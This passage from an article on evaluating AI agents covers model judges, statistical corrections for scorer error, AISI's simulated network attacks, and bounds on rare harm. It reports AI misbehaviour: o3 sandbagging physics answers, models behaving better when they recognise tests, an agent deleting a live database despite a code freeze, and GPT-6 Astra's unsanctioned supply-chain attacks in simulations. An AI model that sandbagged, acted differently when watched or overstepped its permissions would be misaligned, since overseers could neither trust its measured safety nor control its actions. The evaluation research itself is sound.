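Some cheating will get past these precautions, so evaluators should report it separately. For example, if a report states that 40% of runs passed within the rules, 20% passed by cheating and 40% failed, readers can calculate the score under all three scoring rules. Publishing the transcripts lets outsiders check the classification. SWE-bench's maintainers had published transcripts from their leaderboard, so other researchers could assess how much access to later code had affected the results.

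## Language models as scorers, and correcting for scorer error

Language models can grade an agent's work, in addition to searching transcripts for cheating. Evaluators use these model judges when no program can check the result, as with a financial model or a conversation with a customer. Model judges make mistakes, but an evaluator who has expert grades for some of the runs can measure those mistakes and correct the score for them.

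### From run to verdict

A judge needs a record of the run, a rubric that defines success, and instructions for giving a verdict. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (Chong, Abichandani and colleagues, 2026) divides each task into subgoals such as "Agent should enable Wifi". GPT-4.1 judges each subgoal from the user's instructions and the agent's tool calls and conversation with a simulated user. The judge's instructions are to ignore style and to reject any subgoal that required a tool the agent never called, whatever the agent claimed. The judge writes a short argument, then C for complete or I for incomplete. The final verdict is the majority of several such judgments.

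The rubric is in ordinary language, so nobody has to write a new grading program for each suite. But this judge reads only the transcript. Chong and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot check whether a database changed if the transcript doesn't show it.

Some qualities are hard to check with a program. *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) presents MBABench-2.0, a suite of 101 tasks in which agents build financial workbooks from scratch. Programs check 20 of the 129 criteria in its rubric, including whether the final figures are right. GPT-5.6 Sol scores the other 109, which depend on context. For example, it must assess whether row labels are clear, and it must accept units that appear one to three cells away from the numbers they describe.

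### Repeating a verdict, agreeing with people, measuring the right thing

People may call a judge reliable because it gives the same verdict twice, agrees with human graders, or tracks the intended property. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others.

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) compared scorers on 2,160 simulated customer-service conversations from τ²-bench. GPT-4.1 mini judged every conversation twice and gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time. But it agreed on only 56.2% of the conversations with the benchmark's own scorer, which compares the final database with the expected one.

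To find out which scorer was wrong when they disagreed, Im and a colleague labelled 120 of the conversations without seeing any scorer's verdict, and Im weighted the results to represent all 2,160. The judge agreed with the human labels on whether the agent had handled the request correctly 58.4% of the time, and the benchmark's scorer agreed 81.8% of the time. Nearly all of the judge's mistakes were false passes. In one conversation, a customer asked an airline agent to cancel a reservation that the rules did not allow the agent to cancel. The agent cancelled it anyway, the conversation ended politely, and the judge passed the run.

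If the judge had made its mistakes at random, its two verdicts would have agreed only about half the time (0.584² + 0.416² ≈ 0.51). Because it repeated the same mistakes, a majority vote over more verdicts would hardly help. Voting helps more when mistakes vary. When GPT-5.6 Sol graded 90 MBABench-2.0 workbooks three times each, all three verdicts agreed on 90.0% of the criteria. Poeltl and colleagues calculate that independent mistakes would produce 89.7% agreement at the judge's measured accuracy, so many of its mistakes are probably random.

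A scorer's agreement with people is weak evidence that it is accurate if people disagree with each other, or if most runs deserve the same verdict. Im also asked whether the agents had followed company policy. The two labellers agreed on 65% of the conversations at first and on 74% after a meeting to clarify the criterion. A rule that always answers "compliant" would have matched their final labels 68.8% of the time, slightly more often than any of the four scorers in the main comparison did.

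Researchers often correct for such chance agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The labellers' kappa on policy was only 0.31 even after the meeting. Because they agreed so little about what compliance is, comparing a scorer with them cannot convincingly show that it measures policy compliance.

Even perfect agreement with human labels validates a judge only for the question the labellers answered. If experts label whether patches work, their labels cannot be used to test whether the judge recognises patches that maintainers would merge.

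### Planted errors and real ones

One way to validate a judge is to test it on examples whose correct verdicts are known. Poeltl and colleagues did this for the 109 criteria that GPT-5.6 Sol judges. For each criterion, they adapted a correct workbook into two examples, one that clearly met the criterion and one in which the task's author planted an unambiguous violation that was not trivial to find. The judge graded all 218 examples three times, giving 654 verdicts.

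To test the judge on real work, the team then had experts grade 12 workbooks from four agents on every applicable criterion, and compared the experts' grades with 1,152 of the judge's verdicts.

| | Planted errors | Real workbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 98.2% | 96.4% |
| Met criteria that the judge marked as violated | 0.3% | 1.8% |
| Violations that the judge missed | 3.4% | 11.1% |

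Accuracy fell by less than two points, but the share of missed violations more than tripled. Accuracy fell so little because violations were rarer in the real workbooks. Half of the planted examples had a violation, whereas the error rates imply that agents had violated only about 19% of the criteria in the real workbooks. If agents had violated half of those criteria, accuracy would have been about 93.5%.

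Planted errors are probably easier to find because each is a clear fault in an otherwise correct workbook. An agent's workbook may have an unfamiliar layout, several related faults and borderline cases that nobody would have chosen to plant. Planted errors are still useful for checking rare criteria, since 12 real workbooks may contain no violations of some of them, but the scorer's error rates on planted errors should not be used to correct scores from real runs. The error rates from the real workbooks are also uncertain, because 1,152 verdicts on 12 workbooks provide much less information than verdicts on as many separate workbooks would.

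Small error rates also add up when a run has to meet many criteria. If the judge wrongly marks 1.82% of met criteria as violated and its mistakes are independent, a perfect workbook would pass all 109 criteria only about 14% of the time (0.9818¹⁰⁹). MBABench-2.0 therefore allows a few violations at each of four levels of importance, which raises a perfect workbook's chance of passing to 94.6%. The allowance also lets some flawed workbooks pass, so Poeltl and colleagues describe the best agent's pass rate of 16% as an upper limit.

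A judge might also give higher scores to work by its own model. To test this, the team regraded 303 workbooks with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 as the judge. The agent built on Fable 5.1 trailed one built on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 11.3 points under the OpenAI judge and by 11.6 under the Anthropic judge, so there was no sign of favouritism. The Anthropic judge's scores were 1.9 points lower on average, but it ranked the three agents in the same order.

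### Web agents and tool-using agents

In *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) validated judges entirely on real runs. They collected 1,302 runs by four models on five web suites, and six experts recorded whether each run had achieved its goal. A second expert labelled one set of runs and agreed with the first on 89.3% of them. They then tested 12 judges, each combining a model with a way of presenting the run.

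At least 30% of the runs each judge accepted were failures. For the suites' own rule-based scorers, the figure was only 16%, but they rejected 44% of the successful runs. On one WebArena task, for instance, the scorer required exactly "Acadia National Park" and rejected an answer that named the park in a full sentence.

Judges often accepted what the agent wrote about its own work. One agent was asked to open the item in the second row and second column of a page. It opened an item in the first row but wrote that it was in the correct position, and a judge without a screenshot accepted this. Another agent was asked to buy a box of cereal but only put it in the cart, and the judge wrote that it had bought the cereal. More evidence does not always help. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, 64.5% of the runs it accepted were successful when it saw a screenshot of the final page, and 62.1% when it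 also saw a text description of the page's structure. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and stronger judges may be harder to mislead.

The scorers' mistakes also changed the ranking of agents. On WebArena, the success rates were:

| Agent | Experts | GPT-4o judge | Rule-based scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
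| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

On WebArena, the judge and the rule-based scorer both rate Qwen above GPT-4o, while the experts rate GPT-4o nine points above Qwen. Each agent attempted fewer than 100 tasks, so chance may explain part of this gap, but the experts also rated GPT-4o higher on the other two suites for which the team compared success rates.

*DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that use tools on 121 servers. A program checks whether the agent produced the effects that a successful reference run produced. An optional model judge was switched off for all the reported results. Annotators reviewed 750 results from one model and agreed with the program on 74% of them. They confirmed about 95% of its passes, so most of the program's errors were false fails.

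For such a scorer, 74% agreement can mean a large error in the score. If the scorer had passed the agent on 40% of the tasks, wrong passes would account for two of the 26 percentage points of disagreement and wrong fails for the other 24, so the agent's true success rate would be about 62%. One likely cause of the wrong fails is that the program replays recorded server results, so an agent that takes a valid route the reference run never took gets an error and fails.

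The paper's abstract cites a chance-corrected agreement of 0.76 as confirmation that the scoring is reliable. That figure measures how well the annotators agreed with each other about the program's verdicts, not how often those verdicts were right.

### Solving for the true success rate

An evaluator who knows a scorer's error rates can work backwards from the score. If s is the score, p the agent's true success rate, a the false-pass rate and b the false-fail rate, then

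$$s=(1-b)\,p+a\,(1-p)=a+(1-a-b)\,p$$

Subtracting a and dividing by 1 − a − b gives

$$p=\frac{s-a}{1-a-b}$$

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) notes that this is a classic estimator, published by Rogan and Gladen in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. It requires a + b to be below 1, meaning the scorer accepts good runs more often than bad ones.

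The lenient scorer in the worked example gave a score of 0.625 with a = 0.30 and b = 0.05. The corrected rate is 0.325/0.65 = 0.50, which is the agent's true success rate on the suite. If a is really 0.20, the same score gives a corrected rate of 0.425/0.75, or about 0.57. A ten-point mistake in the false-pass rate changes the corrected rate by almost seven points.

The correction can also reverse a ranking. If a second agent scores 0.60 but the scorer passes only 10% of its bad runs, its corrected rate with b = 0.05 is 0.50/0.85, or about 0.59. That is nine points higher than the corrected rate of the agent that scored 0.625.

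Experts usually have to grade some runs to estimate a and b, which adds uncertainty. If they grade m₀ bad runs and m₁ good ones, and the score comes from n other runs, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives the approximate standard error of p as

$$\frac{1}{1-a-b}\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}+\frac{(1-p)^2\,a(1-a)}{m_0}+\frac{p^2\,b(1-b)}{m_1}}$$

With 500 scored runs and 100 graded runs of each kind, the corrected 50% has a 95% margin of about 10 points either way. If experts instead graded 200 randomly chosen runs and the evaluator ignored the judge, the margin would be about 7 points. Using this lenient judge therefore gives a less precise estimate than ignoring it, unless the evaluator already has good estimates of its error rates. If a and b were both 0.05, the margin would be about 6 points, and the judge would be worth using.

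The correction is unusable for very weak judges because it divides by 1 − a − b, which is close to zero for them. In Im's study, about 56.8% of the conversations were successful according to the human labels. GPT-4.1 mini wrongly passed 92% of the unsuccessful conversations (39.9% of all conversations) and wrongly failed 3% of the successful ones (1.8% of all conversations). With these rates, 1 − a − b is about 0.045, so a one-point change in the score would move the corrected rate by about 22 points.

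An impossible result is a useful warning that the evaluator may have misjudged the scorer's error rate. If an agent scores 25% and the evaluator believes that a, the share of bad runs the scorer accepts, is 0.30, the corrected rate is negative. Statisticians often set such a rate to zero to keep it within range. But unless the low score is due to chance, the scorer must accept a smaller share of this agent's bad runs than the evaluator assumed.

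### Grading samples of passes and fails

To estimate a and b directly, experts need a set of bad runs and a set of good ones, but nobody knows which runs are good before they have graded them. The scorer's verdicts are already available, so it is easier to draw one random sample from the runs it passed and another from the runs it failed. Let g₁ be the share of passes that the experts accept and g₀ the share of fails that they accept. The true success rate is then

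$$p=s\,g_1+(1-s)\,g_0$$

For example, suppose a scorer passes 60% of an agent's runs, and the experts accept 50% of those passes and 4% of the fails. These shares are close to what METR found when maintainers reviewed patches. The corrected pass rate is 0.60 × 0.50 + 0.40 × 0.04 = 0.316, or about 32%.

If experts grade 100 passes and 100 fails, the margin is about 6 points either way. Almost all of that uncertainty comes from the passes, because the experts disagree with the scorer on half of them. Grading 158 passes and 42 fails would take the same effort and reduce the margin to about 5 points. To spread the work efficiently, the evaluator should make each sample proportional to

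$$s\sqrt{g_1(1-g_1)}\quad\text{for passes and}\quad(1-s)\sqrt{g_0(1-g_0)}\quad\text{for fails}$$

A small pilot can supply rough values of g₁ and g₀. The best split also depends on the conclusion the evaluation is meant to support. If experts check 42 runs that the scorer failed, and 4% of such runs are actually good, they would expect to find fewer than two good ones. That sample is large enough for estimating the overall success rate, but too small for a claim that an agent lacks an ability, because that claim depends on how often the scorer rejects good work.

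This method makes no assumption about how the scorer's mistakes arise, but g₁ and g₀ are specific to the agent that produced the runs. With the lenient scorer of the worked example, 76% of the passes are good for an agent with a true success rate of 50%, and 93% are good for an agent with a true success rate of 80%. The scorer would pass 82% of the second agent's runs. If the evaluator reused the first agent's g₁ and g₀, the corrected rate would be about 64% instead of 80%. The formula with a and b would give the right answer if those two rates are the same for both agents.

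### Prediction-powered inference

Some judges give a score from 0 to 1 instead of a verdict. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in 2023, can combine such scores with expert grades. The judge grades all N runs, experts grade a random sample of n of them, and the evaluator corrects the judge's average by its average error in the sample:

$$\hat p=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}f_i+\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}(y_j-f_j)$$

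Here fᵢ is the judge's grade for run i, and yⱼ is the expert's grade for run j of the sample. If a judge passes 62.5% of 500 runs, and passes 64 runs in a sample of 100 where the experts accept 51, the estimate is 62.5% − 13% = 49.5%.

The method works because the experts only have to measure the judge's average error. If the judge is reasonably accurate, its error varies less from run to run than success does. With the worked example's error rates, the margin of error for a sample of 100 is about 8 points, compared with about 10 points for the expert grades alone. A bad judge can make the estimate noisier than the expert grades alone.

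*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes a variant that avoids much of this risk. It replaces each judge grade with the average expert grade for runs that received that judge grade. For example, if experts accept half of the runs the judge passes, each passed run counts as 0.5. When the judge gives only passes and fails and the evaluator calculates these averages from the graded sample, the variant reduces to the formula with g₁ and g₀.

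The graded sample has to represent the runs used to compute the score. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* shows that prediction-powered inference can be biased when the two sets of runs differ, for instance if the graded runs came from an easier suite. The correction with a and b remains valid if only the proportion of good runs differs, but not if the judge also makes different mistakes on the new runs.

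### Why error rates do not carry over

A judge's error rates depend on what it is judging, and they can vary widely between agents. If the GPT-4o judge rejected 10% of every agent's good runs, the WebArena results above imply that it accepted about 34% of Qwen's bad runs, 32% of Claude's, 21% of GPT-4o's and 10% of Llama's. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* found similar variation among coding agents, with judges accepting more bad patches from stronger agents.

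Correcting every agent's score with the same average error rates, a and b, cannot fix a wrong ranking. When a and b are fixed, the corrected rate always rises with the score, so the agents stay in the same order. Qwen would stay above GPT-4o on WebArena no matter how carefully the evaluator measured the judge's average errors. The order can change only if the evaluator uses separate error rates for each agent.

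Chong and colleagues measured their GPT-4.1 judge's agreement with a human rater separately for four agents on two suites. Kappa ranged from 0.60 to 0.94, and on both suites it was lowest for the agent built on GPT-4.1 itself. Each figure comes from only 27 to 42 subgoals in about ten conversations, so the differences may be due to chance. The team also counted cases the rater found ambiguous as agreements, which raises the measured agreement.

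Error rates also vary with the type of task. In Lù and colleagues' study, 95% of the runs that the GPT-4o judge accepted on WorkArena were successful, compared with 63% on VisualWebArena. Part of this difference may come from how often the agents succeeded on each suite. It may also be easier to confirm a change in business software than to check whether an agent chose the right picture.

Changing the judge's prompt can reverse the direction of its errors. Im had GPT-5.6 Sol judge the 120 labelled conversations with and without the company's policy. The agent had made a forbidden change to the database in 11 of them.

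| Judge or check | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Fully correct conversations failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini without the policy | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with the policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 0 | 40 |
| Rule comparing expected and actual changes | 0 | 2 |

Adding the policy made almost no difference to the weaker judge, but it made the stronger judge reject most of the correct conversations. An evaluator who had measured Sol's error rates without the policy could not use those rates after adding it.

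The simple rule in the last row checks only whether a task should change the database and whether the agent changed it, not whether the agent made the right change. It did well here because the benchmark's developers had already recorded which tasks require a change. It caught 24 of the 53 conversations in which the human labellers found something wrong with the decision to change or not change the database.

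### Choosing which runs experts grade

The evaluator should sample runs separately from each combination of agent, task type and verdict that the conclusion depends on. A sample drawn from all agents together may contain too few runs from the best agent, which is usually the one people care about. If there are too many combinations, it is better to grade enough runs for the main comparisons than three or four from each combination.

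Grading extra runs on which two scorers disagree can be efficient, because at least one scorer is wrong on each. But the evaluator then has to weight the results. If disagreements make up 10% of runs but half of the graded sample, each graded disagreement should count 0.2 times and each other graded run 1.8 times. Without these weights, both scorers would look much worse than they are. Im sampled conversations by disagreement pattern in this way and recorded a weight for each one.

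Repeated runs of the same task tend to succeed or fail for the same reasons, and scorers tend to repeat their mistakes on them. If an evaluator grades m runs of each task and the results within a task have a correlation of ρ, then N graded runs carry about as much information as

$$\frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent runs. With 12 runs of each of ten tasks and a correlation of 0.5, 120 graded runs are worth only about 18. One run of each of 120 tasks would be a far better use of the experts' time. If repeated runs are unavoidable, the evaluator should calculate confidence intervals by resampling whole tasks, as Im did, because resampling single runs would make the intervals too narrow.

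Experts should grade without seeing the scorer's verdict, which could influence them. If screenshots are not enough, they may need access to the websites, which Lù and colleagues gave their experts. When the intended property has several parts, asking about each part separately makes disagreements easier to understand. In 84% of conversations, Im's labellers agreed on whether the agent had handled the request, but they agreed about policy in only 65%. A single question about success would have hidden this difference.

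When several experts grade the same runs, the evaluator should keep their original grades after they settle their disagreements. The evaluator can then recalculate the result using only the runs on which the experts agreed from the start. When Im did this, the benchmark's scorer still matched the human labels on task success far better than the judge did. If an expert cannot decide about some runs, the evaluator can calculate the corrected rate twice, counting all undecided runs first as successes and then as failures.

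Whenever the evaluator revises the judge's prompt to correct its mistakes on graded runs, the revised judge needs to be tested on a fresh sample of graded runs, because it will probably make fewer mistakes on the runs used for the revision than on new ones.

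## Conclusions about safety

Evaluators use agent scores to support two claims about safety. One is that an agent cannot do a particular dangerous thing, such as break into a company's network. The other is that an agent rarely does harm during ordinary work.

Testing whether an agent can cause harm requires different conditions from testing how often it does. An evaluator testing whether an agent can break into a network should switch off the safeguards that make the model refuse and provide good tools and a generous budget, because a determined attacker may have the same advantages. An evaluator measuring how often a customer-service agent does harm should keep the safeguards, tools and permissions that the agent will have in use. Neither result establishes the other, since a model may refuse every hacking request despite being able to hack, or have that ability and never use it unasked.

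### Claims that an agent cannot do something

A single genuine success shows that an agent has an ability, but a failure is evidence that it lacks the ability only if it had a fair chance to succeed. Successes wrongly scored as failures can hide an ability, and so can obstacles that a real attacker would remove. Kirgis and colleagues collected examples of such obstacles. In some evaluations, tool-use errors accounted for more than half of the failed tasks, and adding a missing tool frequently raised performance by over 10%. Models also refuse tasks or stop working without explanation, and scorers usually count both as failures.

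A low token limit is another avoidable obstacle. Evaluators often restrict the number of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, from AISI, compared seven models and found that each tenfold increase in the computation they used brought a similar gain in performance, with no observed plateau.

When AISI estimates time horizons for hacking, it limits agents to 2.5 million tokens per task. Its report *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that the limit keeps results comparable over time but understates what the models can do. GPT-5.5 succeeded on every attempt at five of the suite's six tasks that take human experts eight hours or more. It also succeeded on every attempt at the sixth when it had no token limit. The limited score is useful for measuring a trend, but it would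 be poor evidence that GPT-5.5 couldn't do the sixth task.

The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* describes a test in which Booz Allen, a US defence contractor, gave each model an attacker's computer but no supporting software, to measure what the models could do alone. Only Claude Mythos reached the end. The firm scored the models on what it could confirm in the network's logs instead of on what they claimed, which is a sound way to avoid false passes. But even with perfect scoring, this result isn't evidence that the other models are harmless, because attackers can add software.

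A few failed attempts are also weak evidence of safety because attackers can try again. If an agent fails ten independent attempts, its chance of success on each could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. Even at 10%, an attacker who made ten attempts would have a 65% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The attacker may get fewer attempts if someone notices the early ones.

### AISI's simulated company networks

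AISI's tests of whole network attacks illustrate how much evaluators can conclude from an agent's success. In a simulation called The Last Ones, an agent must steal sensitive data from a protected database inside a company's network. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the attack as 32 steps grouped into nine milestones, in which the agent explores the network, steals passwords and moves from one machine to another. AISI estimates the whole attack would take a person 20 hours.

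In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in three of ten attempts. It finished 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. A scorer that recorded only completed attacks would have given Opus 4.6 zero, the same as a model that never got past the first step. The number of steps completed is much more informative for a safety team that wants warning before a model becomes dangerous.

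Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves an attack on industrial equipment. AISI warned that this didn't necessarily show that the model was bad at attacking such equipment, because it had got stuck earlier, in ordinary computer systems. The caution was justified, because by May a newer version of the same model had completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six of ten. A company that had relied on the April failure would have been wrong within weeks, even though no new model had been announced.

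AISI concluded from the April result that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone had given it access. It did not conclude that the model could attack well-defended networks. The simulation had no defenders and did not penalize the agent for actions that would have set off security alerts.

Defenders could greatly reduce an agent's success rate. If they had a 5% chance of noticing and stopping the attack at each of the 32 steps, an attack would escape notice only about 19% of the time (0.95³²). An agent that completes 60% of undefended attacks would then complete about 12% of defended ones. The real figure could be lower or higher. Agents in the simulation had no reason to be stealthy, so the test didn't measure how well they could hide.

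AISI then built a harder simulation, Zero Energy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the simulation has stronger security controls and that, unlike in The Last Ones, its designers did not deliberately plant a way in. The agents had to obtain the hash, or scrambled form, of the main administrator's password in the company's research network. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

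With 12 successes in 12 runs, GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate on this network is at least 78% at 95% confidence. But these are 12 attacks on one network, so they provide little information about how often the model would succeed on others. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several ways in which the network differs from real ones:

- It had automated protection on its computers, but no security team and no person or AI responding to incidents.
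- AISI had turned off a group of Windows protections, including one for login secrets, because they did not work well in the simulation.
- The network was small and entirely on the company's premises, whereas most organisations use cloud services.
- A mistake in the router's settings let the agents reach protected internal services without first breaking into the machines that face the outside.

Because of the router mistake, the result can't show that the models would have got in from outside. AISI plans to test starting positions outside and inside the network separately. The result is still strong evidence of what the models can do once inside the network, where they devised new techniques and built their own tools.

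The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as calling the findings "a floor, not a ceiling". This is right about the models' capability, since a larger budget, a better scaffold or human help could improve their performance. But their success rate against real companies could be lower, because a security team could stop attacks that succeeded in the simulation. Peter Haigh, deputy technology chief of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, made the same distinction, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He said the results don't prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. He also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

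AISI ran these tests with the models' safeguards against hacking disabled. That is the right choice for measuring capability, but the results therefore don't measure how often the publicly available models would carry out such an attack.

### What a clean record proves about rare harm

A claim that an agent rarely does harm is about a rate, and a small number of tests cannot establish a very low rate. Suppose an agent completes n independent runs without causing harm. If its true rate of harm is r, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − r)ⁿ. The highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

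$$(1-r)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad r=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

With 300 clean runs, the upper limit on the rate of harmful runs is about 1%. If people use the agent a million times, a 1% rate would mean 10,000 harmful runs. The true number could also be zero, and 300 clean runs aren't enough to tell the difference. To bring the limit down to one in 100,000, the evaluator would need about 300,000 clean runs.

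The calculation assumes that the runs are independent. If the 300 runs are ten runs of each of 30 tasks, and the agent either always or never does harm on a given task, they provide only 30 independent observations. The limit then rises from 1% to almost 10%.

Inferring a low rate of harm from clean verdicts also assumes that the scorer catches every harmful run. If the scorer catches only one in five, 300 clean verdicts show that the rate of *detected* harm is below 1%, so the true rate could be as high as 5%.

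Even with a perfect scorer, the limit applies only to the suite's mix of situations. Suppose one use in 1,000 involves a situation that the suite leaves out, and the agent always causes harm in that situation. A million uses would then produce about 1,000 harmful runs, and more runs on the same suite would not reveal the problem.

METR estimates that measuring a 99% time horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks per range of task length, more than its whole suite contains. An agent with a true success rate of 99% would fail about three of the 300, barely enough to estimate its failure rate. Diversity matters because a uniform set could lack the kind of task that the agent would fail in use.

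The share of broken tasks and wrong verdicts would also have to be far below 1% to measure a 99% horizon. If 2% of the tasks are broken, even a perfect agent scores only 98%, so every model would appear to have a 99% horizon of zero. Errors of this size hardly affect a 50% horizon, so a suite that is good enough for METR's usual measurement can be useless for a claim about high reliability.

### Sampling dangerous situations on purpose

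If dangerous situations are rare, a random sample may miss them. Qi and colleagues argue that evaluations should include such situations deliberately. They cite a coding agent that deleted a live database with records of more than a thousand users, during a freeze on code changes and despite instructions to get human approval first. A suite of ordinary coding tasks might never combine a freeze, a live database and a command that can delete it.

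Qi and colleagues also rated the coverage of seven well-known benchmarks, including SWE-bench and WebArena, and judged that none has operational constraints, social context or the severity of consequences as a main target. These are qualitative expert ratings, not task counts, but they fit the general pattern that benchmark developers choose tasks with a clear result to check.

Their proposed score is a weighted average over the situations s in a test set Q:

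$$\hat T_Q=\frac{\sum_{s\in Q}w(s)\,m(s)}{\sum_{s\in Q}w(s)}$$

Here m(s) measures how well the agent behaved in situation s, and w(s) is the weight of that situation. The result estimates the agent's average behaviour if the weights match how often the situations occur in use, but not if the evaluator gives dangerous situations extra weight, as Qi and colleagues acknowledge. For example, an agent that causes harm in 10% of the tasks in a suite designed around dangerous situations may cause harm in a tiny fraction of its ordinary work.

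This objection is a good reason to report ordinary and dangerous situations separately. Suppose an evaluator tests an agent once in each of 150 ordinary situations and 150 dangerous ones. It does no harm in the ordinary situations and causes harm in 15 of the dangerous ones. The combined rate of 5% describes no real deployment. If dangerous situations make up one use in 1,000, they would lead to about 100 harmful runs in a million uses:

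$$1{,}000{,}000\times0.001\times0.10=100$$

The ordinary situations are a larger source of uncertainty. Even after 150 runs without harm, the rate of harm in these situations could still be about 2%, or 20,000 harmful runs in a million uses. The company found a specific danger with the deliberate sample and can fix it, but it needs a large sample of ordinary use or monitoring after release to narrow its estimate of total harm by much.

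Deliberately chosen samples are often too small to show whether a fix worked. Qi and colleagues tested one agent in 24 situations, changed the system to address its failures, and reduced its violations from four (16.7%) to one (4.2%). The 95% interval around one in 24 extends to about 21%, so the true rate after the changes could be higher than the original 16.7%. The changes also helped all 13 systems in a larger test of 100 situations, which is better evidence that the changes work. Two of these systems had no violations in the larger test, but their true violation rate could still be about 3%.

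AISI reported in September 2026 that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. These attacks reach victims through software they install from someone else. The comparison is a warning about the newer model's conduct, although the simulations don't show how often opportunities for such attacks arise in real use.

### Harm that the verdict leaves out

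An agent's score may not reflect harm it causes, even in situations the suite includes. Suppose a company requires an agent to ask before deleting a customer record, and the agent deletes the correct record without asking. A scorer that compares the final database with the expected one passes the run, because the database would be the same if the agent had asked. Kirgis and colleagues cite web agents that broke written policies about when they needed the user's input.

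Scores also hide the harm done in failed runs, because an agent that refunds a customer double the correct amount gets a zero, the same score as one that does nothing.

For example, suppose a suite produces these results in 100 runs:

| | No harm | Harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Fail | 25 | 5 | 30 |

The published score is 70%, and the agent did harm in 15 of its 100 runs. An evaluator who reads only the failed runs will find five of the harmful ones and miss the ten that passed. Another agent could score 70% without doing any harm. Raising the score doesn't necessarily reduce harm, since an agent that learns to finish tasks without asking permission may pass more often.

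The scorer has to check the agent's actions as well as the final state, because an agent can cause harm while completing a task successfully. For example, it might turn off a security setting, finish its work and turn the setting back on, leaving no trace in the final state. A program can check the list of tool calls for forbidden actions, such as a deletion without prior confirmation, but a person or a model has to review harms that depend on context, such as misleading a customer. The evaluator should record harm separately from success and estimate the share of harmful runs that the review missed, because the upper limit on the rate of rare harm depends directly on that share.

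### Agents that recognise a test

All of these methods assume that an agent behaves the same way in a test as in use. If it behaves better when it recognises a test, the test is unrepresentative even if the tasks otherwise match real work. Reweighting the results by type of work can't correct this, because recognising the test changes the agent's behaviour in every type.

Suppose an agent does harm in 0.1% of runs that it takes for tests and in 2% of all others. If it recognises 80% of the evaluator's runs as tests, the measured rate is

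$$0.80\times0.1\%+0.20\times2\%=0.48\%$$

If the agent never mistakes real use for a test, its rate in use is 2%, about four times as high.

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025), Schoen and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research found evidence of such an effect. They trained models to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information from the user. The rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test, and the team found that this awareness made covert actions less common. The team therefore couldn't rule out that the improvement came partly from the models recognizing the tests.

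Recognizing a test can also lead a model to hide an ability. Kirgis and colleagues quote reasoning from the same research in which o3 expected a penalty for doing too well on physics questions and decided to answer them incorrectly. In another case, o3 considered underperforming and then answered honestly. A scorer that checks only the answers can't distinguish that run from one in which o3 never considered underperforming. Recognition can therefore make a model look safer by lowering both its measured ability and its measured rate of harm.

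Tests built from records of real use should be harder for models to recognise as tests. *RealSWE* and *AgentLogs*, both from 2026, draw on real coding sessions. An evaluator could start an agent partway through a recorded session and observe what it does next. But once the agent departs from the record, the evaluator has to simulate the results of its actions, and an implausible result could reveal the test. The evaluator can check for this by mixing real and simulated sessions and asking the model which are which. Accuracy well above chance would mean the simulation still contains clues.

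Real records also contain few dangerous situations. If one session in 1,000 offers an opportunity for serious harm, 10,000 recorded sessions will contain only about ten such sessions. The evaluator can add opportunities to ordinary sessions, such as a password left in view, but these may lead the agent to suspect a test.

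## Whether suite scores predict results in real use

A more direct way to check a suite is to measure an outcome in real use, such as how often customers accept an agent's work, and see whether suite scores predict it. This tests the tasks and the scorer together. In the notation of the worked example, it compares E_Q[S] with E_P[Y], so a mismatch could come from the tasks, the scorer, or both.

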